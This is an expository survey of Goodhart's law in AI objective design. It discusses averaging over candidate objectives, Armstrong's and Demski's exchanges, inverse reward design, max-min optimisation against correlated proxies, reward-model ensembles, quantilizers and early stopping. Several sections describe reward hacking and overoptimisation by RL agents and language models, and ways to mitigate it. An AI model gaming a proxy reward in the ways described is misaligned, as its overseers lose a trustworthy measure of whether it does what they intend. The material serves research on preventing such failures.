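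Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as an example of the things it should not crush. From a set of labelled objects, it learns that people value about one object in six, and value such an object a tenth as much as a baby. The robot therefore loses 10/6, or about 1.7, points on average when it drives over an unfamiliar object, so it will take one extra turn to avoid an object but not two. In Armstrong's grid, its best route takes nine turns and crosses two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

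The robot never finds out which objects matter, so it wastes some turns protecting worthless ones. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, objects that a powerful system could waste resources on an astronomical scale by serving values that people might have but don't. Armstrong would rather accept that known loss than the likely failure of maximising the wrong thing, especially since he thinks people gain less and less from additional resources.

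### Why correct beliefs leave no predictable disappointment

The mathematical argument for averaging is short. The *AISC team report*, which a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp published in 2023, sets it out for a system that has to choose one action. Let V(a) be the true value of action a, and let U be the evidence, which in the group's version is a proxy score for every action. After seeing the evidence u, the system estimates the value of each action as

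f(u, a) = average of V(a), given U = u.

If the designer has a list of candidate objectives V₁, V₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on given the evidence, the estimate is the weighted average p₁V₁(a) + p₂V₂(a) + …

The system picks the action A with the highest estimate. Once it has seen the evidence, nothing else affects its choice, so A is a fixed action in all the cases where the evidence is u. By the definition of f, the average true value of A in those cases is f(u, A). Averaging over everything the system might have seen gives

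average of V(A) = average of f(U, A).

The left side is the value the system obtains, and the right side is the value it predicted. The result should therefore be no worse than predicted on average, even though the system picked the action with the highest estimate. No other way of using the same evidence does better on average, because for each u no action has a higher average true value than A.

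Raw proxy scores lack this property because of the selection effect that Smith and Winkler described. The adjustment they recommend amounts to replacing each score with an estimate like f.

The argument also covers heavy-tailed errors. In one of the group's examples, true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the standard deviation of the error is random, so a few actions have very large errors. As with power-law errors, the expected true value peaks as the score increases and then falls back to that of an unselected action, but a system that maximises f picks an action near the peak. In another example, which the group calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster", errors cluster around three values. The expected true value rises and falls several times as the score increases, and f rises and falls with it.

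The equation holds only if the system's probabilities match the way true values and evidence actually occur together. It also holds only on average, so a system with perfect beliefs can still do badly in a particular case.

### The robot with two squares

Another of Armstrong's examples shows how badly this can go. A robot stands between two squares. One candidate objective assigns a value of 1 to each turn the robot spends on the left square and 0 to everything else, while the other counts only turns on the right square. The robot gives the first objective a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%, and it cannot learn more.

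Staying on the left square earns an average of 0.501 a turn, and staying on the right earns 0.499. Moving back and forth between them earns only 0.25, because half the turns are spent in the middle. The best policy is therefore to go left and stay there, although a difference of 0.002 a turn seems a poor reason to give the other objective nothing.

Armstrong replies that someone who cared only about the right square would have agreed to this policy before the probabilities were known. At that point, she would have thought the robot as likely to favour her square as the other one. If it goes to the more probable square, she has an even chance of getting 1 a turn, for an average of 0.5, whereas shuttling would give her 0.25 for certain. She objects only once she learns that the other square is more probable.

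Her agreement depends on that symmetry. A robot that always went to the *less* probable square, or one that tossed a coin, would look equally good to her in advance. If she suspected that her objective usually receives the lower probability, she would no longer accept the robot's rule.

The outcome changes when some squares serve both objectives. Armstrong adds a compromise square to one version of the example and a lopsided square to another:

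| Square | Value if the left objective is true | Value if the right objective is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.600 |
| Lopsided | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.702 |

The compromise square averages 0.600 a turn against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot stays there and the true objective gets at least 0.5 a turn, whichever it is. Averaging produces this compromise without a separate fairness rule. The robot also still compromises when its probabilities are somewhat wrong. Armstrong's grid includes a mirror-image square that scores 0.5 and 0.7 on the two objectives, and the robot prefers one of these two squares as long as its probability for the left objective is between 37.5% and 62.5%. With only the left and right squares, lowering that probability from 50.1% to 49.9% would cut the left objective's reward from its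 maximum to zero.

The lopsided square also has a higher expected value than the left one, 0.702 against 0.501. But if the right-hand objective is the true one, which the robot considers 49.9% likely, the robot does worse every turn than if it had never moved. Someone who cared only about the right square would still have agreed in advance, because she could expect (1.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.7 a turn from the lopsided square and its mirror image. Armstrong expects such cases when objectives are directly opposed, and fewer of them when objectives only compete for the same resources.

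### Diminishing returns and Armstrong's four conditions

Armstrong thinks the two-square result looks wrong because the example leaves out something we know about our values, which is that twice as much friendship would not make up for losing all fun. Small changes whose effects on value cancel out will usually do great harm if someone makes each a million times larger. An objective that counts the turns spent on a square does not behave this way.

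He therefore gives both objectives mildly diminishing returns. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(1 + ln n), which is 0.18 after 100 turns and 0.07 after a million. He also assumes that later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones, because otherwise the robot could put off visiting the right square forever without penalty. The robot now keeps returning to both squares, whatever positive probabilities it starts with. As it stays on one square, the value of another turn there shrinks towards zero, while the value of a turn on the other square stays the same.

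*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* applies the same idea to a larger problem. People care about 105 variables. The system can identify five of them, but can only narrow the other 100 down to 1,000 candidates. It has 1,000 units to invest, with diminishing returns on each variable. If it maximises the mean of the five known variables, it puts 200 units into each and ignores the rest. If it maximises the expected mean of all 105, it also invests in the uncertain ones. But if some of these need 40 times as much investment as the others for the same increase, it leaves them barely above zero.

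In the last version, the true value is the *lowest* of the 105 variables people care about, so losing any one of them ruins the outcome. Of the 1,000 variables, 40 take more resources to raise. The chance that people care about at least one of these is about 99%, so the system has to raise them all. The system still averages over candidate objectives. Each candidate contains a minimum, but this is different from judging a policy by whichever candidate rates it lowest.

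The example leaves out much of the difficulty, because the system has a complete list of variables and knows that more of each is never worse. Armstrong mentions both limits, and a commenter doubts that any system could do the necessary calculations for everything people care about. But the example shows that much of the behaviour people blame on averaging comes from the candidate objectives they average.

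He concludes that a designer need not unduly fear Goodhart effects under four conditions:

1. The system maximises the weighted average, and not just the most probable candidate.
2. The ideal objective is among the candidates, and its probability isn't unduly low.
3. The designer has put the candidates on a common scale.
4. Where the ideal objective has diminishing returns, the designer has included them.

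A robot that pursued only the most probable objective would stay on the left square and earn an average of 0.501, instead of the 0.600 it could earn on the compromise square. The candidate objectives need a common scale because one with bigger numbers has more influence on the average. If the left square paid 10 a turn only because its objective used smaller units, a robot maximizing the average would go left at any probability above 1 in 11.

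Armstrong thinks the condition about the ideal objective is the hardest to ensure. Learning methods often give simple hypotheses higher probabilities, while what people want is probably complicated. The ideal objective may therefore get a low probability for no good reason, or be missing from the list, and he agrees that relying on averaging would then be foolish.

### Reading a stated reward as evidence

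A designer could build the list of candidate objectives by treating the objective she wrote down as a clue to the one she meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues worked out an early version of this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps with dirt, grass and targets. She never thinks of lava, so the function has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally will drive straight through lava.

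Their method assumes that designers tend to pick reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If the true objective is w, the probability that Alice writes down a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β × average true value, under w, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training).

The constant β expresses how skilled the reward designer is. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible true objective and uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities based on the proxy she chose.

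Suppose Alice could have written one of two proxies, one that makes the robot take a longer path along the dirt and one that makes it cut across the grass. The first candidate objective values the dirt path at 1 and the shortcut at 0, and the second reverses these values. If β is 1, Alice would choose the dirt-path proxy with a probability of 73% under the first candidate and 27% under the second. If the robot initially considered the candidates equally likely, her choice of that proxy raises its probability for the first candidate from 50% to 73%. If β is 5, that probability rises to 99%.

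Each candidate has two versions, one that penalises lava and one that doesn't. The training maps contain no lava, so both versions give the same value to everything the robot does there and predict the same choice of proxy by Alice. Her proxy is therefore no evidence about lava, and the two versions keep their prior odds. The robot learns what she thinks of grass but remains uncertain about what she thinks of lava.

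Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps in which 5% of the cells were lava. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. It also avoided lava when it had no lava detector and was given only 50 raw features whose values differed between terrains. It did worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target.

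Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, had these robots plan for the worst of a sample of candidate rewards rather than average over them. They point out that maximising the expected reward is the same as maximising the mean of the candidate rewards, which throws away the uncertainty that the inference produced. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, its mean is 0 and an averaging robot will cross it freely.

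A supporter of averaging can answer that those probabilities are badly chosen, because unfamiliar terrain is more likely to wreck a robot than to benefit it. If −10, 0 and 10 have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the mean is −4 and the averaging robot will take a detour. Armstrong's vase example works the same way, since the robot thinks an object may be valuable or worthless but never that people want it smashed. In both cases the protection comes entirely from the prior, and Alice's stated reward can't correct a prior about something she never considered.

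Averaging does better in another of their tests. The robot has two sensors that always agree in training, so Alice's proxy doesn't show which one she meant to rely on. On the test maps, one sensor identifies some cells as targets while the other identifies them as grass. If a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, these cells average 0.4. An averaging robot will therefore prefer a cell that both sensors identify as a target, unless that cell is much further away.

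### Mixtures of wrong objectives

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski raises several objections to Armstrong's position. The most basic is that if a somewhat wrong objective is unsafe to optimise, so is an average of several, because the average is also somewhat wrong. It may take more optimisation to make the average fail, but he sees no reason to expect the failure to be much less severe.

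One reply is that the harm depends on how large the average's errors are and which policies they affect. Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true value for every policy. At worst, it underrates the best policy by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε, so the chosen policy's true value is at most 2ε below the best. For any policy, the error of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the candidates' errors. If one of ten equally weighted candidates overrates a policy by 20 and the others rate it correctly, the average overrates it by only 2. Averaging therefore helps when the candidates misjudge different policies, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share. For example, a designer who forgot about lava may have left it out of every candidate.

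*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives Demski's worry some formal support. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The agent would do better following a policy that uses no such information. A mixture can't contain more information about the true objective than its designer put in. But if the designer's beliefs are correct, averaging cannot do worse in expectation than the baseline policy, because the baseline is one of the options the system compares. The result therefore gives reason to worry about mixtures with the wrong candidates or weights.

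A commenter on Demski's post suggests that a mixture of candidate objectives will often push the optimiser towards the true objective. If a designer mistakes endorphins for the whole of human happiness, a system that maximises them might fill the universe with drugged rats. If she instead splits the weight equally between endorphins and another sign of happiness, lives that are actually happy will score fairly well on both measures, while the drugged rats will score well on only one.

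Demski answers with the example of a system that assigns equal probability to two objectives, making paperclips and making staples. It could make an object that serves as both, but such an object might need more material than either alone, and then the system would make whichever of the two needed less. This example is like Armstrong's robot with only two squares, while the endorphin case is like the version with a compromise square. Nobody can tell in general which kind of case a designer faces. The commenter expects that whatever really causes happiness will usually raise most measures of it. That is plausible, but Demski is right that it is a further assumption.

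### When the true objective is not on the list

Demski also objects that the guarantees for Bayesian reasoning generally require realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses on the list is correct. Otherwise, the system's beliefs may never settle, and can keep swinging from one wrong candidate to another as evidence comes in. He thinks the assumption is unrealistic for any system that is a small part of the world it reasons about, because the world is more complicated than any probability distribution the system can use. He also doubts that people have a true utility function for the list to include.

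*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026), which studies how to choose among a language model's answers after learning about the reward from preferences, still assumes that the true reward is in the class of functions it considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it approximately. But the update can be feasible even if every candidate is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their own method will fail if the prior gives no weight to anything close to the true reward. For example, if their robot saw terrain only as mixtures of red, green and blue, a reward that was a weighted sum of those colour values would be unlikely to represent what Alice wants.

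Armstrong agrees that his approach needs realizability and offers a way to obtain it. He defines the desired objective as the output of a process that starts from observations of people and applies explicit assumptions about how their behaviour reveals what they value. Whatever the process produces is the right objective by definition, so a sufficiently large list will contain it and realizability holds. The designer then has to judge whether the assumptions are right, which she can't determine from the mathematics of averaging.

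He also thinks that the list need not anticipate every future problem, as long as the system will recognise a problem when it arises. A commenter proposes a related condition, under which the true objective can be missing as long as some candidate rejects every plan that the true objective would reject. That is easier to satisfy, but it suits a system in which a single candidate can block a plan, whereas in an average the other candidates can outweigh the one that rejects it.

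### Calibration

Even if the list of candidate objectives includes the true one, the probabilities assigned to them may be bad. Demski thinks overcoming regressional Goodhart requires calibration, which Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee. A system whose prior rules out upward bias in its estimates may not correct them even after experience shows they run high. Demski imagines a system whose top options, with estimates above 0.99, turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower all of those estimates to 0.5 and choose an option with an estimate of 0.989 instead.

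Armstrong's post includes a correction of this kind. Suppose people would value one object in three if they saw the results, but they first tell the robot it is one in twelve. After some accidents, they revise this to one in nine. When someone points out that they keep underestimating, they move to one in six and stay there. The robot can detect that its designers always correct in the same direction and never far enough, so it adopts one in three. Driving over an object now loses an average of 3.3 points instead of 1.7, and the robot will take three extra turns to avoid one.

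This works well when errors are frequent and small. The robot learned about the bias because it had already smashed too many things that people valued, and that correction may not apply to its first irreparable mistake. Demski notes that calibration comes only with experience, so it offers little protection against extreme options the system has rarely or never encountered.

### Outvoting the true objective

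Demski's last objection applies even if the true objective is on the list with a substantial probability. Suppose it has a weight of 0.4, and the optimiser finds a change that would cost it 4 points and gain 3 points for each of the other candidates. The average changes by

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = +0.2,

so the optimiser makes the change. The weight of an objective sets a rate of exchange and does not entitle it to a share of the results. At a weight of 0.4, the optimiser will accept a true loss of up to 1.5 points for each point that the others gain, and at a weight of 0.01 it will accept up to 99.

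As a first estimate, Demski suggests that only a weight above one half guarantees that the optimiser will take the true objective into account. Suppose that every candidate objective ranges from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w. A policy that scores 0 on the true objective and 1 on all the others averages 1 − w. The policy that is best for the true objective averages at least w. If w is more than one half, the second policy always has the higher average. Otherwise, the optimiser may choose the first.

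Armstrong answers that such complete neglect happens only if the true value is roughly linear in resources. If the true value falls steeply when something important runs short, the loss will outweigh the other candidates' gains before the shortage becomes total. In the example with a weight of 0.4, any true loss above 4.5 points would have stopped the change.

Suppose an optimiser divides ten units of a resource between two uses, with x units going to the first and 10 − x to the second. The true objective, which again has a weight of 0.4, values only the first use, and the other candidates value only the second.

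| True value | Value to the others | Units for the true objective |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 − x | 0 |
| ln x | 10 − x | 0.67 |
| ln x | ln(10 − x) | 4 |

In the first row, a unit adds 0.4 to the average if it goes to the true objective and 0.6 if it goes elsewhere, so the others get everything. In the second, the optimiser stops taking units from the true objective when 0.4/x equals 0.6. Steep losses keep the true objective from losing everything, but it still gets less than a tenth of the resource, and with a weight of 0.01 it would get only a thousandth. When all the candidates have diminishing returns, the true objective gets a share equal to its weight. Armstrong's reply is correct, but steep losses protect people only if the candidate objectives include them and the true objective has a reasonable weight.

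Demski mentions another rule with the same effect, which is to raise each candidate's value to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Any plan that gives one candidate a value of zero then scores zero overall. For the ten units, maximising x^0.4 × (10 − x)^0.6 again gives the true objective four units, because the logarithm of this product is the average in the last row. Demski expects this rule to have problems too.

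He grants that things will usually go better than in the worst case. The candidates with substantial weight all fit what people have said and done, so a plan that scores well on most of them is unlikely to score terribly on the rest. But their scores agree most for plans similar to those people have already judged. There are more unfamiliar plans, and the candidates' scores for them differ more, so a powerful optimiser is likely to find its highest averages among them.

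### Approximate beliefs as a second proxy

Most of these objections concern systems whose beliefs fall short of those assumed in the derivation. The AI Safety Camp group calls the assumed beliefs "ideal", meaning that they come from a well-specified prior and include everything the system knows. In a footnote to the *AISC team report*, the group admits it is philosophically confused about what makes beliefs ideal and whether a situation has only one ideal set. A real system has to estimate these beliefs, because good priors are hard to specify and exact updating takes too much computation. The system then maximises the average under its estimated beliefs, which is a proxy for the average under the ideal ones. The group calls the result a second-level Goodhart's law.

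This can happen with the school's lesson plans, whose true values have a variance of 1. The school believes that its trial marks have an error variance of 1, so it halves every mark to estimate the plan's value. This is right for ordinary plans, but one plan in ten is unusual, with an error variance of 9, and the school should divide its mark by ten. If the school tries 1,000 plans, the best mark among the 900 ordinary ones will be about 4.5, and the best among the 100 unusual ones about 7.9. The school expects the unusual plan to be worth 4.0 and adopts it, but it is worth only about 0.8. With correct beliefs, the school would have adopted the ordinary plan, which is worth about 2.3.

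The group simulated a similar case with "safe" actions, whose true values vary little, and "unsafe" ones, whose values vary a lot. When the system had to estimate its beliefs, the unsafe actions brought the Goodhart effect back. A designer could add beliefs about how far her estimated beliefs are from the ideal, but those would also be estimates, which would create the same problem at a third level. The group doubts that further levels help but hopes that the first does, since estimated beliefs may leave a smaller gap than a proxy that ignores uncertainty.

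The argument for going left for ever also assumes that the robot can't learn more. If it could spend one idle turn finding out which square counts, it would earn 1 on every later turn instead of an average of 0.501, so asking is better when three or more turns are left. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using their method, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* develops the method that way. A commenter on Demski's post argues that a well-designed system would ask whenever its plan scored very badly on a plausible candidate objective, because the answer would be so valuable. Demski agrees that such a system would investigate, but not without limit. Eventually it will be unable to gather evidence that separates the remaining candidates, and it will then apply its full optimisation pressure to whatever mixture is left.

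## The case for caution: worst-case choice and limited optimisation

A designer who distrusts the average score across the candidate objectives can have the system choose the option with the highest worst-case score instead. She can also keep the average, or even a single proxy, and limit how far the system optimises it. Both precautions guard against some errors but give up value when there was no error.

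### The average and the minimum

Suppose the school has three candidate objectives: problem-solving, retention and speed at arithmetic. It doubts that speed is what matters, but can't rule it out. It compares its current lesson plan with two new ones:

| Lesson plan | Problem-solving (50%) | Retention (40%) | Speed (10%) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 9 | 8 | 1 | 7.8 | 1 |
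| Moderate | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Current | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

Choosing the plan with the highest average would lead a school to adopt the ambitious plan, while choosing the one with the highest minimum would lead it to keep its current plan, even though that plan has the lowest average of the three.

In return, the school can guarantee that it won't fall below its baseline, as long as the true objective is on the list. To do this, it scores each plan by its improvement on the current one. The current plan then scores 0 on every candidate objective, so the plan with the best minimum must score at least 0 on all of them, whatever probabilities the school assigned. If it averages instead and speed turns out to be the true objective, it loses 3 points.

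Choosing by the minimum ignores probabilities, so the school would reject the ambitious plan even if speed had only a one-in-a-million chance of being the true objective. To reach the same decision by averaging, it would have to give speed a probability of at least two-thirds. The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that such probabilities exist for any finite table, as long as the school can also choose between plans at random. Choosing by the minimum therefore amounts to averaging with very pessimistic probabilities instead of the ones the school believes.

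### Armstrong's case against the minimum

Armstrong makes a similar point in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He imagines a system that knows every variable people might care about, but not which ones they do care about. Some variables add to the total value, while others may be necessary for anything else to have value, as the existence of conscious minds might be.

If only one of a trillion trillion variables is necessary, letting a random one go negative is almost certainly harmless. An averaging system takes that risk when the benefit elsewhere is large enough, but a system that maximises the minimum treats every variable as necessary.

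The result can be much worse than excessive caution. Once one of these variables is negative, the worst-case value is zero, however well everything else is going. Suppose the world is worth a million under the candidates that don't need that variable. The system would let that value fall to 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of repairing the variable, because its expected minimum would rise from zero to a billionth. Armstrong concludes that there is no limit to the value such a system might sacrifice.

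He admits that the comparison is a little unfair, since he designed his average carefully but simply took the minimum of the same candidates. Better candidates would make the minimum behave more sensibly, but improving them means adding information about trade-offs, and that information can also be used in an average.

His general argument, which he says is not fully proven, is that anyone who prefers the minimum must have a reason to expect the average to fail somewhere. They can estimate how bad that failure would be and include it in the average. For example, the school may fear that pupils who never learn to calculate quickly won't be able to catch up later. It can then score the ambitious plan at −50 for speed instead of 1. The plan's average falls to 2.7, and the school adopts the moderate plan, which protects speed fairly well without giving up all the expected improvement.

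This works only when the designer can name the failure she fears, because she can't assign a penalty to one that nobody has thought of. Armstrong concedes that people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, so in practice the cruder minimum may be safer. However, the minimum is taken only over the listed candidate objectives, so it is no safer than the average if none of them penalises lava.

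A commenter on the post describes a case that seems to call for judging options by their minimum rather than their average. An opponent with a limited number of landmines places them where a vehicle is most likely to drive over one that works. Suppose there are two roads and one working mine. A driver who thinks either road is equally likely to be mined gets the same average outcome from both, so averaging gives her no reason to avoid taking the left road every day. If she does, the opponent will learn to mine it. If she tosses a coin instead, her risk is one half wherever the mine is, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

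The reply holds when someone can choose the objective, or the errors in the proxy, in response to what the system does. People who manipulate the feedback a system learns from can do this. An objective that is merely unknown doesn't change in response to the system's choices, so Armstrong's argument still applies to it. But the optimizer's curse, a milder version of the same problem, arises even without an opponent.

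### Training against every correlated proxy

Taking the minimum requires a set of candidates, and few designers have a list of them. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng define the set by correlation instead. They start with a proxy, a baseline policy and a number r between 0 and 1. The candidates are all the reward functions whose correlation with the proxy is r over the situations and actions that the baseline policy produces. Their method, max-min policy optimisation, trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards.

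There are infinitely many candidates, but a formula identifies the worst one for any policy. If P is the proxy, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the baseline policy, every candidate on the same scale has the form

r × P + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E is an error that is uncorrelated with P and also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The worst error is most negative in the situations that the new policy visits more often than the baseline did, after allowing for the part of the change that follows the proxy. This leads to their theorem:

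gain in true reward ≥ r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

Here p is the new policy's average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the baseline. To calculate it, one takes the relative change in how often each pair of situation and action occurs, squares it, and averages the squares using the baseline's frequencies as weights.

Suppose pupils currently spend equal time on drills, puzzles, projects and revision. The proxy scores drills and puzzles at +1 and the other two at −1, and r is 0.6. A timetable of half drills and half puzzles has an average proxy score of 1, and so does a timetable of only drills. The first has a χ² of 1, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The second has a χ² of 3, and its bound is 0.6 − 0.8 × √2, or about −0.53. The second bound is negative because, under one of the candidate rewards,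 puzzles are very good and drills are worse than average.

The theorem holds only if the true reward is in the set and the new policy does only things the baseline policy sometimes does. The correlation places no limit on rewards for behaviour the baseline never shows, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. The method therefore rules out any new behaviour that an optimiser might discover. Underestimating r is safe if the policy's average proxy reward is positive, because it only lowers the bound, but overestimating r can make the guarantee false.

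Liu and colleagues compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which maximises a single proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They tested both methods on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering grid world, and a language model. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion stood in for the true objective.

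| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, baseline | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79,700 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| True reward, ORPO | −666 | −12.8 | −49,700 | 9.1 | 16.5 |
| True reward, max-min | −750 | −11.0 | −48,200 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| Worst-case gain, ORPO | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Worst-case gain, max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −0.1 |

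Max-min training improved the worst case in all five settings, in some by a very large amount. These gains are measured in standard deviations and exclude trajectories that entered situations the baseline never visited. Max-min training also earned more true reward than the baseline in every setting, while ORPO earned less than the baseline in the pandemic simulation. ORPO earned more true reward than max-min training in the traffic, tomato and language model settings, but Liu and colleagues point out that it was tuned using the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have.

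But all the worst-case gains are negative. A policy that copied the baseline would have a worst-case gain of 0, so none of the trained policies maximises the objective in the theorem, and the theorem doesn't rule out any of them doing worse than the baseline. The method also needs a second network to estimate how much more or less often the new policy does something than the baseline does, and Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of this estimate matters a great deal.

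The choice of r matters too. In the traffic simulator, they trained policies with eight values of r from 0.1 to 0.8, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a true reward above the baseline's. They chose 0.3 because it had the best estimated worst case, which a designer can calculate without knowing the true reward. They suggest starting with a moderate value when there is no other information.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. This shrinks the set of candidates, so guarding against the worst case sacrifices less reward. In the pandemic simulation, the true reward rose to −9.9, the best result of any method. The worst-case gains over this smaller set were positive: 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. They fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues evaluated the policies with the features of the true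 reward, some of which they had left out of training. The guarantee therefore depends, again, on knowing every feature that might affect the true reward.

### Ensembles of reward models

A designer who learns her proxy from comparisons can also create candidate objectives by training an ensemble of several reward models. The models may agree on the examples in the data but differ on unfamiliar answers. If three models score one answer at 6, 6 and 6 and another at 9, 9 and 1, the second has the higher average, about 6.3, but the first has the higher minimum. The designer can optimise the minimum, or the average minus a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement.

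Two studies from 2023 established the approach for language models. Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, concluded that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Liu and colleagues included Eisenstein's ensemble method in their language-model test. It raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min training and 16.51 for ORPO. The ensemble had the lowest true reward of the three methods despite reaching the highest proxy score. This is one test with a small proxy model, but it fits the 2023 verdict. An ensemble could also be combined with max-min training by supplying it with a better proxy.

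Like an average, the minimum can't correct an error that all the models share, such as a bias towards long answers that they learned from the same judges.

The same limit applies to other methods that treat disagreement as a warning. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward for an action when several estimates of its long-run value disagree, or when simulated annotators do. She reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in small grid worlds. Her argument assumes that the reward's expected error is bounded by an increasing function of disagreement. This assumption fails when all the estimates and annotators confidently make the same mistake.

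### Quantilizers

The other kind of caution is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method for this called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks actions by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q of what a baseline policy would do. If the baseline is human trading and q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the 1% of human trades with the highest proxy scores.

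Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the proxy leaves out. It can be any function that is never negative, and nobody has to know what it is. The baseline policy takes action a with probability π₀(a). Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely, so the quantilizer's probability for any action is at most π₀(a)/q. Therefore

expected cost = sum of (quantilizer's probability of a) × c(a) ≤ sum of (π₀(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × baseline cost.

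If the baseline policy has an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%.

Heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty through very rare outputs, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't make any output more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

The bound fails if good outcomes count as negative harm. Suppose half the baseline's actions do 1 unit of harm and half do 1 unit of good, so the average harm is 0. The top 1% might all be harmful, for an expected harm of 1, but the bound would be 100 × 0 = 0. Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Ten decisions with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence of actions 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as under the baseline, so the bound is useless for harm that depends on the whole sequence.

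According to a comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, another theorem is more important. If a designer knows only that the average cost under the baseline policy is bounded, no other method does better than a quantilizer. Any action might carry all of the cost, so a policy can keep its expected cost within 1/q times the baseline's in every case only if it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows, so no other policy within the limit has a higher average proxy score.

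The comment describes best-of-n sampling as a simpler method that is almost as good. It makes no action more than n times as likely as the baseline does, so its expected cost is at most n times the baseline's. For the school's lesson plans with normal errors, best-of-100 yields a plan worth about 1.8, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 yields one worth about 1.9. Both limit expected cost to 100 times the baseline's. The best of 10,000 plans would be worth about 2.7, but the limit would rise to 10,000 times the baseline's. The quantilizer gives up nearly a third of that value in a case where the extra optimisation would have been harmless.

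*Explained Simply* suggests choosing q according to how much risk one will accept in exchange for capability. That choice is hardest when the baseline policy almost never succeeds. If only one action in a million solves the problem, q has to be about one in a million for the quantilizer to solve it reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the baseline harm. Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to one contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Sampling works for a moderate q, but drawing a million candidates for each decision would take a lot of compute.

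### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop training, based on the same geometry as the theorem about misordered policies. Each policy is a point, and each reward function is an arrow. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser moves along the proxy's arrow until it hits a face, then slides along that face to the next one. Each turn widens the angle between its path and the proxy's arrow, so moving the same distance increases the proxy reward by less. The true reward falls when the path is more than 90° from the true reward's arrow.

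The designer doesn't know where the true arrow points, but she may know that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow, its angle with the true arrow is at most φ + θ. The true value can't fall while this sum is at most 90°, which is the same as requiring

cos φ ≥ sin θ.

The left side is the proxy's current gain per unit of distance, divided by the gain per unit from moving straight along the proxy's arrow. The designer can calculate this ratio without knowing the true reward, and she stops when it drops below sin θ.

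For example, if θ is 30°, she stops when the rate of gain falls below 0.5. On a path at 70° to the proxy's arrow, the rate is 0.34. She should already have stopped, because the path might be at 100° to the true arrow. If θ is 10°, the threshold is 0.17 and she can continue on the same path, which is at most 80° from the true arrow.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the stopping rule prevents overoptimisation if θ, the assumed bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is correct. If the proxy's rate of gain also declines steadily, the rule finds the policy on the training path with the best worst-case value over all rewards within θ of the proxy, so early stopping is then a form of worst-case choice. If the real angle is larger than θ, however, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind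 a learned reward, or by comparing the proxy with expert judgements. A designer therefore needs some evidence about the true objective before using the rule.

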